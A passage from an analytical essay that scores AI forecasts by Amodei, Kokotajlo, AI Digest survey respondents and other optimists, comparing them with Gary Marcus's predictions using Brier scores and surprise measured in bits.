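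| Claude's share of merged code reaches 90% | Strict deadline | Half lost per year | Half lost per six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| September 2026 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| March 2027 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.13 |

If Claude reached 90% in September 2026, the yearly discount would raise Amodei's score for the whole prediction from 0.11 to 0.31.

Amodei's forecast about "essentially all" of the code had a deadline of March 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, reported that Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, hadn't written any code for over two months. The forecast was true of Cherny and some colleagues, but the company-wide figure for May suggests that it wasn't true of Anthropic as a whole. Because Amodei said "may", which is scored as a probability of 0.4, his Brier score for the failure is 0.16, much better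 than the 0.42 for a failed forecast at 0.65.

He has since been more relaxed about dates, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had progressed about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". That margin is reasonable for a ten-year forecast, but it is two to four times as long as the period he allowed for the prediction about code.

### Kokotajlo's essay of 2021

The best evidence for the boosters is a much longer forecast. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like*, a story of AI progress from 2022 to 2026. He wrote the most plausible version of 2022 he could, assumed it had happened, and did the same for each later year. He gave no probabilities and said he fully expected reality to diverge quickly from the story.

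He got much of the overall direction right. He expected companies to turn language models into chatbots, then have them write notes to themselves while working on a problem, then combine them into larger systems that could act as assistants. He was less accurate about other subjects and some of the dates.

| Event | In the essay | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| AI matches human experts at the board game Diplomacy | 2025 | 2022, with a caveat |
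| The US and China fight over chip exports | 2024 | 2022 |
| Developers let models run longer instead of making them bigger | 2025 | From late 2024 |
| AI assistants do serious paid work | 2026 | By early 2026 |
| New factories ease the chip shortage | 2024 | The shortage got worse |
| AI propaganda helps split the internet into separate territories | 2024–2026 | Little sign of it |

If a grader treats the dates as deadlines, the chip dispute and the Diplomacy result both earn full credit because they came early. The CRPS would count them as errors of two and three years. Kokotajlo also questioned the Diplomacy result, telling Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that the successful program, Cicero, was "kind of cheating" because its human opponents didn't know they were playing against an AI.

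He also deserves different grades for predicting the arrival of assistants and for explaining it. He thought developers would produce them by training language models on games. Companies instead trained them on mathematics, programming and web research, as he told Collier. He had overlooked how expensive it would be for a model to process video games, and how little extra revenue it would bring.

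### How good was the essay?

Jonny Spicer graded 35 predictions from the essay's first three years in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025). He spent about an hour and relied mostly on intuition.

| Year | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong | Score with half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 83% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 70% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 56% |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 67% |

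(Spicer's own totals for the last two grades are each one too low. The figures here are the sums of his yearly rows.)

The strict hit rate is 54%. It declines from year to year, as one would expect when each year of the story builds on the last. Spicer thought the technical predictions were generally more accurate than those about society, and that Kokotajlo had underestimated AI's capabilities. Kokotajlo's later scenario, *AI 2027*, overestimated the pace of progress. The AI Futures Project estimated that actual progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted.

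Other verdicts come from people close to Kokotajlo. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says "He got it all right" before listing several errors, but its writer, Scott Alexander, also helped write *AI 2027*. Spicer changed several grades after showing them to Eli Lifland, who helped write *AI 2027* too. A panel that included some critics might have been stricter.

The essay's Brier score depends on what probability a grader assigns to its predictions. If the grader assigns 90% to all 35, the average score is 0.27, which is worse than assigning 50% to each. At 70%, the average is 0.22. Using 70% seems fairer, because Kokotajlo warned readers not to expect the details to come true.

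It is even harder to say how surprising the essay was. Alexander points out that in 2021 hardly anyone except researchers and hobbyists had talked to an AI. Collier recalls that few people were predicting such high revenue. But Kokotajlo later commented under the essay that many readers who thought advanced AI was more than 20 years away had told him the story seemed about right. He also recalls that acquaintances at Anthropic and OpenAI thought so at the time.

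Spicer rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to go on), and multiplied this by a correctness score from 0 to 2. The products average 3.37 and the correctness scores average 1.43. Dividing the first average by the second gives the average difficulty of what Kokotajlo got right, 2.4, which is between "expert consensus" and "speculative but on trend". Everything that Spicer marked plainly wrong had a difficulty of at least 3. These scores suggest that Kokotajlo's successes were mostly sensible extrapolations, with a few bolder predictions such as the size of the largest training run in 2024.

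Suppose Kokotajlo gave every prediction 50%. If informed people in 2021 would have given each one 40%, he gains about 4.5 bits over the 35 predictions. If they would have given each one 60%, he loses about 2.5 bits. Nobody recorded those probabilities, so we can't tell whether his surprise score is positive.

Kokotajlo proposed a different comparison, challenging anyone who held the errors against him to produce an equally detailed and more accurate story that they had written in 2021. That is a fair way to compare him with other forecasters, but it doesn't remove the problem of selection. He wrote the essay for a workshop on such stories, and people might be discussing a different participant today if another story had come true. Grading every story from the workshop would show how unusual his accuracy was.

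### What optimists expected of 2025

A survey avoids that problem because it records every respondent's forecasts, including the bad ones. At the end of 2024 the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, began asking people for forecasts about 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed the answers of 421 respondents. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The respondents were much more optimistic about AI's abilities than the public, though most also saw a serious risk of disaster.

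| Question | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
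| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The survey respondents overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified and underestimated it on Cybench and OSWorld. Their 80% ranges for the five benchmarks contained the result 81% of the time on average, whereas the 95% ranges given by Yaniv and Foster's volunteers did so only 43% of the time. The comparison slightly favors the survey, because fewer than half of its respondents gave usable ranges, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest.

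The respondents, a group of AI enthusiasts, made their largest error on AI companies' revenue, which they underestimated. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but Epoch AI doesn't think this explains the whole gap. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. They also overestimated how much the public would worry.

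The survey also asked for probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official risk levels. The median answers were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy (acting without human control) and 30% for biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The medians' Brier score is 0.26, about what answering 50% each time would have scored. Three questions are too few to show much, however. A fourth question, about persuasion, has no score because OpenAI dropped the category.

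Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 did slightly worse at forecasting benchmarks than those who expected them later, but the difference was well within what chance could produce. This comparison is unusually fair because both groups answered the same questions.

### Three scores for six claims

The survey covers easily checked numbers, so it can't replace a test of loosely worded claims. Taylor's collection of forecasts for 2025 contains six claims about what AI would be able to do, from people who mostly expected progress along current lines. The selection follows the same rule as the one for Marcus and leaves out forecasts about jobs or unusual research methods.

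Besides Musk and Amodei, the list includes Aidan McLau, who gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Another forecaster expected AI to score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, about twice the best actual score. A third predicted that a model as good as o3 would fit on a machine with 256 gigabytes of graphics memory by the end of September.

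Miles Brundage predicted AI capabilities that "could cause" an incident with hundreds of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Taylor marked this "likely false" because she saw no strong sign of it. But OpenAI raised its risk level for biological and similar weapons that year, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2 could give meaningful help to people with only basic training. Half credit seems reasonable, because the prediction is arguably true if it was about what AI could do in the wrong hands, but false if it required a clear demonstration.

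| Claim | Grade | Probability | Brier | Baseline | Surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities (Brundage) | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Smarter than any one human (Musk) | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.10 | −0.93 |
| 90% of the code (Amodei) | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.15 | −0.90 |
| o3's ability in 256 gigabytes | 0 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.50 | −0.74 |
| A Millennium Prize problem (McLau) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.10 | −1.17 |
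| 75% on Humanity's Last Exam | 0 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.20 | −3.00 |
| All six | 0.13 (average) | | 0.46 (average) | | −6.7 (total) |

Only McLau stated a probability. Brundage's baseline comes from the survey's question about weapons, and the other baselines are estimates. Musk's baseline is the counterpart of the 0.90 used for Marcus's prediction of no AGI.

The boosters scored very poorly. Marcus, by comparison, averaged 0.89 on his nine claims, with a Brier score of 0.10 and a surprise total close to zero. No reasonable choice of baselines would close the gap. The boosters' surprise total depends heavily on the claim about Humanity's Last Exam, which its author didn't hedge. Reading that claim as a probability of 0.7 instead of 0.9 would reduce their total loss from 6.7 bits to 5.2.

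But the two samples aren't equivalent, because Marcus published a complete list in advance, while Taylor collected remarks from many people, which she calls a "convenience sample". She warns that people who make striking near-term forecasts are likely to be those who expect the most from AI. A booster who expected nothing dramatic in 2025 had less reason to post about it.

Deadlines at the end of 2025 also leave out claims that came true soon afterwards. A DeepSeek model roughly matched o3 in the last quarter of 2025, so the claim about 256 gigabytes would earn at least 0.84 if credit halved with each year of delay. Julian Schrittwieser predicted in 2025 that models would be able to work alone for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. Anthropic cites METR time horizons, measured at 50% success, of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 for Claude Mythos Preview, so the prediction is true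 at that success rate.

### Are the famous claims just advertising?

A booster could object that Musk and Amodei were promoting their companies, and that their remarks are weak evidence about people who forecast seriously. Both men benefit when investors expect rapid progress. Nolan (2026) noted in Fortune that Anthropic published its figure of more than 80% while preparing to sell shares to the public. Greenblatt thinks Amodei has an incentive to exaggerate the speed of AI progress and the accuracy of his own predictions.

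This is a good reason not to treat their scores as representative of everyone who believes in scaling. Kokotajlo and the survey's respondents did far better. Their claims are still worth grading, because investors and officials heard them as forecasts.

Critics use slogans too, such as AI "hitting a wall," an idea Marcus says he came up with in 2022. His review of his predictions includes the phrase's spread to major newspapers, which shows his influence but not that he was right. GPT-4 and the reasoning models proved the phrase wrong if it meant that AI would soon stop improving, but it could also have meant that the returns from scaling alone would eventually shrink, a prediction with no deadline. In 2023 he also suggested that OpenAI "might someday" look like WeWork, the office company that collapsed, and that wording makes the claim almost impossible to refute. Marcus writes for a newsletter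 with 50,000 subscribers, so he too has something to gain from a memorable phrase.

A fair comparison would pair "hitting a wall" with Musk's guess, and Marcus's dated list with Kokotajlo's essay or the survey. Speakers who don't want a remark to count as a forecast can say so before the deadline. Amodei instead treated his own remark as a forecast when he told Benioff it had come true.
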